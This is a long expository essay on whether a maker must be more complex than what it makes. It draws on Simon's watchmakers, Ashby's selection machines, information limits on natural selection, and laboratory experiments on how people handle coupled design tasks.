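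People seldom make things from a complete plan that they worked out themselves. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo says that the carpenter who built a fine ship may be "a stupid mechanic, who imitated others, and copied an art", even though the ship gives us an exalted idea of his ingenuity. The art had improved over many ages through trials, mistakes, corrections and controversies. Philo suggests that many worlds may likewise have been botched before this one.

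Hume's shipwright is not simpler than his ship, since his brain has far more parts than the ship does. What fails is the inference from the quality of the ship to the understanding of the man who built it. A defender of the principle could reply that the whole tradition of shipbuilding is the real builder, and that the tradition is complex enough. But much of what the tradition contains came from the sea, which sank the worse ships, and the sea is not a designer. (Experimenters have since tested whether people can improve a device in this way without understanding it.)

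### Dividing the product into modules

A maker with limited understanding can also work on the product a piece at a time. The best-known argument for this comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He must complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one he is working on.

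Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs to add only ten parts in a row to finish an assembly, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰, or about nine in ten. Simon concluded that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make each watch.

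The right figure is about half that. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an engineering course at MIT, gives the correct calculation. Let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step. Adding one more part takes on average T = 1/(1 − p) attempts, and before each attempt the watchmaker has to put together all the earlier parts. So if S(k) is the expected number of steps for an assembly of *k* parts,

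S(k) = T × (1 + S(k − 1)), with S(0) = 0,

which works out as

S(k) = (Tᵏ − 1)/p.

Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps to make a watch and Hora needs about 1,174, so Hora is 1,973 times as fast. Simon's figure was too high because he counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts. Five steps is the average loss from an interruption, but nine in ten of those attempts run to the full ten steps.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on the rate of interruption. If the rate falls to one in a thousand, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora. Hora is then only about one and a half times as fast. Stable assemblies matter most when a job is long compared with the usual gap between interruptions.

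Simon told the story to explain why complex systems that evolve tend to consist of parts within parts, but dividing a system this way also reduces how much its maker has to understand. A watch with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If the ten components in each of Hora's assemblies affect only one another, the whole watch has 4,995 such pairs, and Hora never has to think about more than the 45 in one assembly at once.

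Real modules affect one another, so Simon required only near-decomposability, in which interactions are strong within modules and weak between them. According to Psych Safety's summary of his paper, *The Architecture of Complexity*, each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and over a longer period responds only to the overall behavior of the other parts. Simon's example was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions within them. The air in each room soon settles to one temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. An engineer can study one room for an hour without knowing much about the rest of the building, and can later treat each room as having a single temperature.

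This also shortens descriptions. *The Architecture of Complexity*, a set of University of Colorado course notes, sums up Simon's view as "there is no conservation law of complexity", meaning that a complicated system can have a simple description. Hayek held nearly the opposite view of the mind. He thought each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining them all. If brains turn out to be nearly decomposable, that part of his argument fails.

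Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, finds the assumption of near-decomposability a little optimistic. The links that cut across modules are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. Saltzer adds that the right division can be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible. These objections are serious because they mean a maker needs a good deal of understanding just to choose the modules. Yaneer Bar-Yam has argued that for some large engineering projects no division is good enough.

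Once a workable division exists, however, nobody needs to know the whole system. Saltzer gives the example of naming computers on the internet. The manager of names for American universities lets MIT assign names within its own portion, and MIT lets each laboratory name its own machines, so about 450 million computers could have unique names without anyone knowing them all.

### Selecting what nobody could design

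The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby found a way round the limit that requires even less understanding of the product. In *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), he treated chess as a test of whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He answered that it can, if the designer lets it use information from its own experience. According to the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's papers in a later collection, the true designer is therefore the combination of the builder and the environment that informs the machine.

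Ashby's answer is consistent with the limit on description length, because the extra bits come from outside. But AlphaZero learned to play strongly from the rules alone, which shows that strong play does not need extra bits and that Ashby's answer was, if anything, too cautious.

In 1956 Ashby extended the idea from chess to any problem too hard for people, proposing an "intelligence-amplifier". He argued that possible answers are easy to produce. If one reads the left and right turns of air molecules as binary digits, the digits from a cubic centimetre of air encode the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than 100,000 times a second, along with every false equation of the same length. In his account, a child who scribbles symbols at random becomes a mathematician by no longer writing the wrong ones. He concluded that intelligence consists mainly of selecting among possible answers.

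A designer can choose a test and let a machine do the much larger job of finding something that passes it. Ashby defended this idea against a possible objection, that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, by comparing the designer to a stoker who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. The stoker does not break the law of conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Selection can also work in two stages. If someone decides to call a plumber named Green rather than one named Brown, that is a choice of one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits.

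Ashby had already built a small machine that worked like this, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. If the needles did not settle at their central positions, the machine changed its own settings and tried again. It drew these settings from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He did not know which combinations would work, but he knew that the machine would come to rest only when it had found one.

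The obvious difficulty with trial and error is time. Ashby considered a problem of 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values, which gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Trying one a second would take a number of years nearly two thousand digits long, and trying a million million a second would shorten that number by only about twelve digits. But if one can test each component separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take little more than a day.

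Ashby expected many real problems to lie near the easy end of this range. He cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had calculated how many elements a relay would need to operate in a circuit that could perform every possible switching function. The number was enormous, but engineers used relays successfully because the functions they wanted had hidden simplicities and split into separate groups of variables. This is also a reason to doubt that a brain has to resemble Hayek's patternless table. Ashby thought social and economic systems probably split up similarly, but he admitted nobody had studied the question enough. His method therefore relies on much the same property as Simon's, although the machine may be able to exploit it without anyone first working out where the divisions lie.

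Selection also requires some understanding of what to model and what to test for. Ashby imagined a machine that would search for a form of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Nobody could try out millions of societies, so he proposed searching in a fast-running model and applying the answer to the real society. Someone has to supply that model, and it has to be right about the features that matter. The test has to be right too, so the designer has to know what would count as a solution, even without understanding the solution itself. A police state might meet all three of Ashby's conditions, and the machine would accept it because nobody had ruled it out.

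### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) is about regulators, though it might seem to prove that makers must be as complex as what they make. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome within bounds despite disturbances, and it needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances calling for different responses.

To prove this, suppose that twelve disturbances can occur, that the regulator has four responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. The regulator must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, which then lead to at least three different outcomes. In general, *d* disturbances and *r* responses leave at least *d/r* outcomes. Each doubling of the number of responses can at best halve the number of outcomes, and limiting the twelve disturbances to one outcome requires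 twelve responses.

Hayek's counting argument is close to this law. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva 2015) shows how much Hayek took from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the bibliography of *The Sensory Order* lists several of Ashby's papers from the 1940s. Hayek was right that an apparatus that responds differently to 2ⁿ kinds of object needs 2ⁿ responses. But this argument compares the apparatus with the whole range of objects it might have to respond to, so it is little help in judging whether the apparatus is more complex than any one of them.

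The law of requisite variety limits builders only where they have to regulate something while building. The watchmaker Hora has to handle telephone interruptions, and he needs only one response, restarting the current assembly. The law does not connect the number of his responses with the number of things the finished watch can do. A maker can even build a regulator with more responses than he could list, as Ashby did when he set values in the Homeostat from a table of random numbers.

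Controlling the finished product is different from building it. Keeping it within narrow bounds requires a separate response for each behaviour that calls for one, which may be far fewer responses than the number of things it can do. Switching off a lathe is one response to countless faults, because a stopped lathe is acceptable. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so its pilots and automatic systems need many more responses. *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Conant, 1981), the collection of Ashby's papers, places his paper on requisite variety under regulation and control. The law does belong there, since it does not rule out building something that the builders cannot control.

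### What would count against each argument

Hayek's limit assumes that one person is trying to explain a brain without outside help, and that the brain's responses have no pattern that would shorten the description. If researchers found a compact account of a brain that let a person follow, step by step, why it reached a particular decision, that would be strong evidence against the limit. A computer that only predicted the decision would not refute Hayek, since he allowed for such a machine.

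Counterexamples to the designer-complexity principle are harder to find, because a clear one would need a measure of complexity that applies to both maker and product, and a maker that takes in no outside information. Human makers take in outside information all the time, so ordinary artefacts neither refute nor support the principle.

Simon's argument assumes that most effects stay inside the module where they start. Engineers can check this by changing one part of a working system and seeing how far the effects spread. If every module in a project passed its own tests but the combined system repeatedly failed, that would count against relying on modules. If people designed a large system in advance and it worked even though every change spread through all of it, that would show that makers can sometimes do without modules.

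Ashby's method assumes that recognising a good answer is much easier than producing one, and that the test can detect partial success. The method would be much less promising if selection kept failing to make progress on problems that people could solve by understanding them. Requisite variety is a theorem, so no observation can refute it. Observation can only show that people misjudged how many disturbances needing different responses a particular controller faces.

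## How much complexity natural selection can build up

Unlike Ashby's selecting machine, natural selection doesn't need anyone to choose its test, because organisms that leave more offspring pass on more copies of their genes. The genes of a population therefore come to carry information about its surroundings. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give the example of a cactus, which suggests a dry climate to anyone who finds it. Selection can get facts about the world into a design without anyone knowing them. But each generation can add only a limited number of bits, and copying errors keep destroying some of them.

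### Bits gained per generation

Suppose a breeder keeps the best quarter of a flock as parents. Picking one quarter out of four takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so this choice puts at most 2 bits of information about the breeder's preferences into each parent. If a fraction *f* of the offspring become parents, the limit is −log₂ *f* bits.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this to two parents with 16 children, of whom 2 survive. One child in eight survives, so the limit is 3 bits. Larger families raise the limit only slowly. A fish that lays two million eggs and leaves two survivors has a limit of about 20 bits, but it falls far short of that because most eggs die for reasons unrelated to their genes.

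Selection can also act only on differences between organisms. In *information geometry 16*, the mathematician John Baez shows that, with a suitable measure of learning, the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness. A population of identical organisms therefore learns nothing, even if many of them die.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first well-known estimate of how much information natural selection has built up over the history of life. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he measured the information in a set of genes by how unlikely the set would be to arise by chance, much as functional information does. He showed that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness that a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His value for that loss, 0.199, corresponds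 to 0.29 bits per generation. He concluded that the ancestors of the higher animals had gained roughly 100 million bits (about 12 megabytes) in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, or 0.2 bits a year. The estimate is rough because he took 0.199 from a hypothesis that evolution adjusts mutation rates to keep such losses small, rather than from measurements.

Sexual reproduction can make the gain much faster. The physicist David MacKay showed this in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) with a model genome of *G* positions, each good or bad. The genome's fitness is the number of good positions. Without recombination (the shuffling together of two parents' genes), a child differs from its parent only by a few new mutations, and the population gains at most about one good position per generation.

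With recombination, children differ from one another far more. If half of a genome's G positions are good and the positions vary independently, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G/2 across the population. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if only the better half breed, the next generation averages about 0.4√G more good positions than the last. For a genome of a million positions, that is a gain of 400 in one generation. Shuffling the survivors' genes then restores most of the variation for the next round.

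MacKay counted each extra good position as a bit, so a population can gain hundreds of bits from a choice worth only one bit per parent. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain how this is possible. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states from what they would be without selection. For a population of *N*, they prove that the average gain per generation is at most

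kNC,

where *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection in bits, which depends on how much fitness varies. Keeping the best quarter has a cost of exactly 2 bits. The factor *N* appears because the population draws its parents *N* times, and each draw can carry information.

Earlier limits, including Kimura's, lack this factor because their models leave out chance. Suppose that one organism in 100 carries a useful gene variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over, so making its success certain gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If only the carrier breeds, the variant takes over in one generation, but the cost is also 6.6 bits. In such a population, weak selection over many generations can gain up to 100 bits for each bit of cost. Strong selection mostly makes the variant spread faster, which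 does not increase the number of bits gained.

The new limit is very high. With 10,000 breeding organisms, two parents each and a cost of selection of only 0.03 bits, it allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues think a gain this large is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

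MacKay's result also depends on the assumption that each position contributes to fitness independently. If genes work only in particular combinations, recombination can break up the good combinations. In *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, Cohen and Kessler simulated bacteria that pick up genes from their surroundings and found that they evolved much faster. But they too added up the effects of separate positions, so their simulation supports MacKay's arithmetic without testing his assumption.

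### The error threshold

A lineage must also preserve what it has gained. Suppose that an organism passes a message to ten offspring, with a 1% chance of an error in each character. For a message of *L* characters, the expected number of perfect copies is

10 × 0.99ᴸ.

A message of 280 characters leaves 0.6 perfect copies per parent. Perfect copies therefore become rarer every generation and eventually disappear, even if selection removes every damaged one. A message of 140 characters leaves about 2.4, enough for selection to preserve it. The limit is the length at which each parent leaves one perfect copy, which is ln 10 / −ln 0.99, or about 229 characters.

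The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the general form of this limit in 1971. If the error rate per character is *u* and a perfect message leaves *σ* times as many offspring as a damaged one, the longest message that selection can preserve has about

L = ln σ / u

characters. For a given length, the error rate at which this happens is the error threshold. In the example, damaged messages left no offspring at all, so *σ* was effectively the ten offspring needed to replace one parent. If damaged messages leave five offspring for every ten that a perfect one leaves, the maximum length falls from 229 characters to 69. Increasing the number of offspring does much less than improving the copying. With damaged copies still leaving none, a hundred offspring raise the maximum to 458 characters, while a tenfold reduction in errors raises it to about 2,300.

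Eigen's result poses a puzzle about the origin of life. Accurate copying needs enzymes, and the genes for those enzymes are long, but without accurate copying selection could not have preserved long genes. (Only characters whose change does harm count towards the length, so a genome can be much longer than the limit if most of it does nothing.)

Recombination relaxes this limit as well, because it can bring together undamaged parts of different genomes. Without it, as Hledík and colleagues report from earlier work by Chris Watkins, a population of *N* can preserve only on the order of ln(N)/u bits, whatever the cost of selection. With free recombination and weak selection, the information preserved for each bit of cost is about

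N / [u(1 + 4Nu)].

In a simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each of which came in a better and a worse form, selection preserved 88 bits of information. This required only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. No gene held more than a small fraction of a bit, but together the genes moved the trait they influenced far from the value expected by chance. Human height depends on many genes in a similar way.

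Yudkowsky argued in his essay for a tight bound on meaningful DNA, but acknowledged in an addendum that a simulation with sexual reproduction failed to match it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. For large populations, the formula above reduces to 1/(4u²), which scales the same way. In real populations, Hledík and colleagues expect other factors, such as genome size, to set the limit first.

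### The drift barrier

Since accuracy matters so much, one might expect selection to improve copying until physics prevents any further improvement. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch and his colleagues have argued that chance stops the improvement earlier. In a population of *N* asexual organisms, a mutation with a small advantage *s* is

2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

times as likely to take over as a mutation with no effect.

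If one in a thousand of a microbe's offspring has a harmful new mutation, a slightly better copying enzyme that prevents 1% of these mutations has a selective advantage of about 0.00001. In a population of 100 million, the better enzyme is 2,000 times as likely to take over as a neutral change. In a population of 10,000, it is only 1.10 times as likely, and an enzyme that is worse by the same amount is 0.90 times as likely. Most random changes to an enzyme that works well make it worse, so copying accuracy would decline in the smaller population. The drift barrier is the level of accuracy at which further improvements are too small for selection to preserve them against chance.

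The evidence broadly fits. Humans have a much smaller effective population than the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and make several dozen times as many errors per letter of DNA in each generation. But a human generation also includes many more rounds of cell division, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of the enzymes themselves.

Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, propose a different explanation for mutation rates. Within a phylum, the number of functional mutations per genome per generation is roughly constant, although genome sizes differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that genomes store nearly as much information as they can, so mutation rates are close to the highest that genomes can tolerate. The constant number is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, since the drift barrier also depends on the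 total harm across the genome. A better test would compare species with similar genomes but very different population sizes.

### Peaks that selection cannot reach

Biologists picture fitness as a landscape, in which each possible genome is a place and its fitness is the height. Selection moves a population uphill by small steps. Whether the population can reach a high peak depends mostly on epistasis, meaning that the effect of changing one gene depends on the others.

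In the late 1980s, Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues studied how much selection can achieve using the NK model, in which each of *N* positions contributes to fitness in a way that depends on *K* others. If the positions don't interact, there is only one fitness peak, and a population always reaches it. In a bacterium with 5 million DNA letters, about three quarters of the letters in a random starting genome are wrong, so selection must correct nearly 4 million to reach the peak. If every letter interacts with every other, there are many local peaks, and evolution stops at one of them after about ln(3L − 1) improvements in a genome of *L* letters, or about 17 for this bacterium.

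Peck and Waxman use this extreme case to criticise a common measure of what selection has built, which counts the DNA letters that selection protects from change and assigns two bits to each. At the top of any peak, every change does harm, so this method gives 10 million bits for the bacterium in both cases. But on the landscape with maximal interaction, selection altered only about one letter in 300,000 and left the rest random. Real genomes probably lie between these extremes, since epistasis is common but most genes do not interact strongly with most others.

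A population cannot reach some targets even when it is not stuck at a fitness peak. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which rules of behaviour a population of realistic size could evolve in a realistic number of generations, if selection responds only to a rule's average performance. He showed that some simple rules can evolve, such as responding when every condition in a given set holds, provided that the conditions vary independently.

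Natural selection cannot build up parity rules. Suppose an organism receives 100 on-off signals and should respond when an odd number of the signals in some hidden group are on. If the signals vary at random, a rule based on any wrong group is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. All 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 wrong groups therefore score the same, as in Silva's problems where every hidden choice must be right at once. A person who saw 110 examples with the right answers could almost certainly find the group by solving simultaneous equations. But organisms may never need such a rule.

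Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) that reaching even a local peak can take too long. On some landscapes, every uphill path leads to a single peak, but a population that takes one beneficial mutation at a time may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of genes. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find a peak quickly if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. In such cases, a population can still keep improving for a very long time without reaching a peak.

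Enrique Muro and colleagues (2025) suggest that life once reached a search limit and got around it. In *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, they compared the lengths of genes and proteins across 6,519 species. In bacteria and other simple cells, genes and proteins grew longer together. Around the origin of eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up animals and plants, average protein length levelled off at about 500 amino acids, which take 1,500 letters of DNA to encode. Genes kept growing, but most of the new DNA did not code for protein and could help regulate when genes were active.

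Muro and colleagues explain this change in protein lengths by the growing difficulty of finding longer proteins that work. They compare it to the way some search problems suddenly become harder at a critical point. The change is clear in the data, but the explanation is less secure, because proteins could have stopped growing for other reasons, such as the difficulty of folding long chains correctly.

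### Whether selection favours complexity

A population can gain information without becoming more complex. A parasite that loses its eyes and gut may be adapting well to life inside its host. Darwin made a similar point when he asked what advantage an intestinal worm could get from being highly organised.

The maximum complexity of organisms has increased over time, and *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi, 2008) discusses two ways this can happen. In a driven trend, a general bias pushes lineages towards greater complexity. In a passive trend, lineages can become more or less complex, but life began close to the minimum complexity it needs to survive, so there was much more room to gain complexity than to lose it. Miconi thinks the overall trend was passive, which would explain why bacteria still flourish. He adds that under some conditions selection can prevent any growth in complexity.

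Selection still matters in a passive trend. Most random combinations of parts do nothing, but small changes to a working system are much more likely to produce another one. Selection preserves working systems, so lineages can build on them and reach complex forms that random assembly would almost never produce.

### The conservation-of-information dispute

William Dembski, a mathematician who supports intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks claim that selection cannot create information. They argue that a search can only return information that someone or something had already put into it.

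Their argument builds on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over all possible landscapes. For example, if there are three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible landscapes. If the first candidate scores 1, four landscapes remain, and each of the other two candidates scores 1 in exactly two of them. The first score therefore doesn't help a search method choose which candidate to test next, and the same holds for landscapes of any size.

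In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and Marks compare the chance *p* that a blind search succeeds with the chance *q* that a better search succeeds. They call log₂(q/p) the better search's active information. One of their examples is a program by Richard Dawkins that starts with random letters and evolves a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 27 possible characters in each place, the line is 133 bits. The program finds it quickly because Dawkins stored the line in the program and scored each attempt by how many characters matched.

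They then argue that finding a better search is at least as hard as finding the target blindly. If the possible searches succeed with an average chance of *p*, at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with chance *q* or more, since otherwise the average would be above *p*. Picking such a search blindly therefore takes at least log₂(q/p) bits, which is as much as the search saves.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption about the average is doubtful for living things. It treats every landscape as equally likely, and nearly all possible landscapes are random. The population geneticist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 2007 that on a random landscape, changing one letter of a genome is as harmful as replacing every letter at random. Real organisms tolerate small changes much better than that. Every person is born with dozens of new mutations, and most people are healthy.

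Felsenstein argued that ordinary physics makes fitness landscapes fairly smooth, because most things interact only weakly with most others. Selection can use this regularity even if no one put it there. Dembski and Marks can still ask why the laws of nature are so regular, but that is a question about physics, and selection works whether or not anyone can answer it.

There is a sense in which their claim is right, since the information that selection adds to a genome comes from the environment, as it did for Ashby's chess machine. But it does not follow that the environment got its structure from a mind, or that the organism is no more complex than its ancestors. Dembski and Marks's criticism is fair for Dawkins's program, where the programmer supplied the answer. (How much programmers supply in more open simulations, such as those with digital organisms, is a question for experiment.)

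### Limits that a designer can avoid

An engineer can avoid the error threshold in the earlier example by storing each character three times and restoring the majority version whenever the copies disagree. This reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. If the restoring step works reliably, a 280-character message then survives intact in about 92% of copies, instead of 6%. Cells correct errors too, but selection had to build their repair systems from changes that each spread at the time. The drift barrier also limits how far selection can refine these systems, whereas an engineer can choose a better code even if its advantage is one part in a million.

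Designers can also cross valleys in a fitness landscape, reaching improvements whose intermediate steps are harmful. Suppose an improvement needs two changes, each of which occurs once in 100 million births, and the first reduces fitness by 5% on its own. A population of *N* then produces about *Nu*²/*s* organisms with both changes per generation, where *u* is the mutation rate and *s* is the loss from the first change. A population of 10,000 would produce about one such organism every 50 billion generations. A population of a billion would produce one about every 500,000 generations, and chance would eliminate many of those before they spread. An engineer who understands why the two changes work together can make both at once.

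The no-free-lunch theorems apply to designers as much as to selection. On average over all landscapes, an engineer who knows only the scores of the candidates already tested does no better than someone who guesses. Even an engineer with a complete formula for one of Kaznatcheev's hardest landscapes would have no known way to find its peaks quickly. But engineers can change the landscape. Dividing a machine into modules, as Simon recommended, replaces a rugged landscape with a smoother one.

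## Experiments with people who design and copy

After a machine is divided into modules, someone must still adjust the parts inside each module, which affect one another. Researchers have measured in the laboratory how many interacting parts a person can adjust unaided, and have tested whether people can improve a device they do not understand.

### How much coupling one person can handle

Frey and Hirschi (2002), in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design*, gave twelve people a simplified design task on a computer. Each person adjusted sliders until every gauge was within a target range covering 5% of the gauge. The gauges moved only when the person pressed a button, much as an engineer learns the effect of a change only by running a test. Participants could not use pens, paper or calculators.

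In the uncoupled tasks, each slider moved only its own gauge. In the coupled tasks, every slider moved every gauge. One task with three sliders followed these equations, where the *x*'s are slider positions and the *y*'s are gauge readings:

y₁ = 0.683x₁ − 0.658x₂ + 0.317x₃
y₂ = 0.658x₁ + 0.366x₂ − 0.658x₃
y₃ = 0.317x₁ + 0.658x₂ + 0.683x₃

Raising the first slider to correct the first gauge therefore moves the second gauge almost as far. Participants saw only the gauges, not the equations.

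With two sliders, people took 40 seconds on average when the sliders were coupled and 24 when they were not. The time for uncoupled tasks rose linearly with the number of sliders, but each extra slider multiplied the time for coupled tasks by about 3.4, so a coupled task with five sliders took about 39 times as long as one with two. Frey and Hirschi stopped at five because many people in pilot tests became frustrated with six and would not finish.

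People also worked differently on the larger coupled tasks. With two sliders, they tried each one and then moved fairly directly to the target. With three or more, they seemed to wander, and in one typical run almost half of the moves led away from the target. Some people concentrated on two gauges and got those right, but the others were still far off.

Frey and Hirschi think that memory is part of the reason. Four numbers describe a coupled task with two sliders, and most people can remember four rough numbers. A task with five sliders takes 25. People who cannot remember how the sliders work have to search roughly at random. If they search a region about 3.4 times as wide as the target in each direction, every extra slider multiplies the expected number of tries by 3.4. This explanation is rough, since the same growth rate fits the two-slider tasks, which people solved by a different method.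 Frey and Hirschi suspect that the fit to the two-slider tasks is a coincidence.

The limit applies to people without tools. With a pencil, someone could move each of five sliders once, note the effect on every gauge, and solve five equations. The standard method for solving *n* equations takes about 2n³/3 arithmetic operations, or about 80 for five sliders and 670 for ten. If the time needed kept growing as Frey and Hirschi measured, an unaided person would need more than eight days without a break for ten sliders. The pencil method works only if the effects are proportional and fixed, which they often are not in real machines.

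The experiment bears on axiomatic design, a doctrine that treats the independence of a product's functions as a self-evident principle and rejects coupled designs. Frey and Hirschi instead see coupling as a practical problem that comes from the limits of human designers. They think a coupled design can be worth the extra design effort if it is cheaper or simpler to build, at least when only two functions interact.

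Difficulty grows at different rates in different tasks. Grogan and de Weck (2016) report in *Collaboration and complexity* that, in an experiment by Kaushik Sinha, the effort people needed to assemble molecular models grew as a measure of structural complexity raised to the power 1.48. Doubling the complexity therefore multiplies the effort by about 2.8, whatever the size of the model. This is much slower than exponential growth, in which each added part multiplies the effort. Flager, Gerber and Kallman (2014), in *Measuring the impact of scale and coupling on solution quality for building design problems*, found that the quality of students' building designs fell exponentially as the number of variables increased. Coupling mattered about as much as the number of variables when there were two or three, but it mattered less in larger problems, perhaps because these already had more variables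 than the students could explore, coupled or not.

### Adding people

Grogan and de Weck extended the slider task to teams. They recruited ten groups of three, mainly from graduate engineering programmes at MIT, and gave some tasks to individuals and others to pairs or whole groups. In the team tasks, one person's slider could move a gauge that only another person could see. Team members could talk but could not look at one another's screens, which showed no numbers.

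| Task | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uncoupled variables | 14 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Three coupled variables | 37 s | 128 s | 132 s |
| Four coupled variables | 106 s | 341 s | 653 s |

These are median times. After allowing for practice and for differences between groups, Grogan and de Weck estimated that each extra coupled variable multiplied the time by 2.85, and each extra uncoupled one by 1.31. The 2.85 is somewhat below Frey and Hirschi's 3.4, perhaps because participants no longer had to press a button to update the gauges.

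Adding people made every kind of task slower. Three people took roughly three to five times as long as one, so they used nine to fifteen times as much total working time. Even the uncoupled tasks took longer, because the person with the slider had to ask someone else where the gauge was. The estimated time grew as n^0.91 for uncoupled tasks and n^1.45 for coupled ones, where *n* is the number of people. The slowdown from adding people did not appear to depend on the number of variables, but each of the largest team tasks produced only ten results, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

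Grogan and de Weck treat these costs as an upper bound because they chose a job that gains nothing from being shared. One person could do all of it, and nobody brought special knowledge. Real teams exist because the work needs more time or knowledge than one person has, but some of the cost also applies to them. Louis Bucciarelli, the professor who told the story about the telephone, observed that engineers spent less than half their time on what he called "legitimate design acts". They spent the rest clearing up ambiguities and working out what they needed to know and how to work with others.

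A team is therefore a poor way to handle a problem with too much coupling for one person. Extra people help once someone has found a near-decomposable division of the work, in which each person's part has few links to the others.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People made good bows and boats long before anyone could write equations for them, although the dimensions of a bow interact much as the coupled sliders do. One explanation is that each generation copied the best versions it knew and kept any small improvements, as Hume's Philo suggested about ships. In 2019, Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and his colleagues published the results of an experiment, run in Lille, that tested whether this process can improve a device that nobody understands.

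The device was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, while weights further out at the top and right give it a better start, so the best setting is a compromise.

The researchers arranged 140 students in 28 chains of five. Each student had five trials to make the wheel faster and could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. In half the chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

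In the chains without written theories, the average speed of the wheels on the last trial rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding of the wheels did not improve. The average score on the test of understanding was 4.60 out of 10 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

Written theories did not make the wheels improve faster. Most students noticed at most one of the two principles. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle mostly tried balanced wheels. They did better than others on test questions about that principle and worse on questions about the starting push. Students who inherited a theory about the starting push showed the reverse pattern. A partly correct theory thus led students away from experiments from which they would have learned the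 other principle.

Selection could find a fast wheel fairly easily in this task. Someone who tried 25 settings at random and kept the fastest would, on average, end up with a setting faster than 96% of all possible settings. The students also did not search at random. Olivier Morin, a researcher who took no part in the study, pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided settings that were bad for both acceleration and speed. He added that understanding technology imperfectly is different from not understanding it at all.

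### The objection from technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of how technology accumulates focus on social skills, such as teaching and imitation, and neglect people's ability to reason about physical objects. François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, was working on this argument when the Lille results appeared and seemed to contradict it.

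*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports a possible fault in the test of understanding. "No difference" was never the right answer to any of the ten questions. A student who expected the three answers to be right equally often would choose it about three times and be wrong each time. This also makes the scores hard to interpret. Someone who guesses among all three answers should score about 3.3 on average, while someone who ignores "no difference" and guesses between the other two should score 5. The Lille averages of about 4.5 lie between these.

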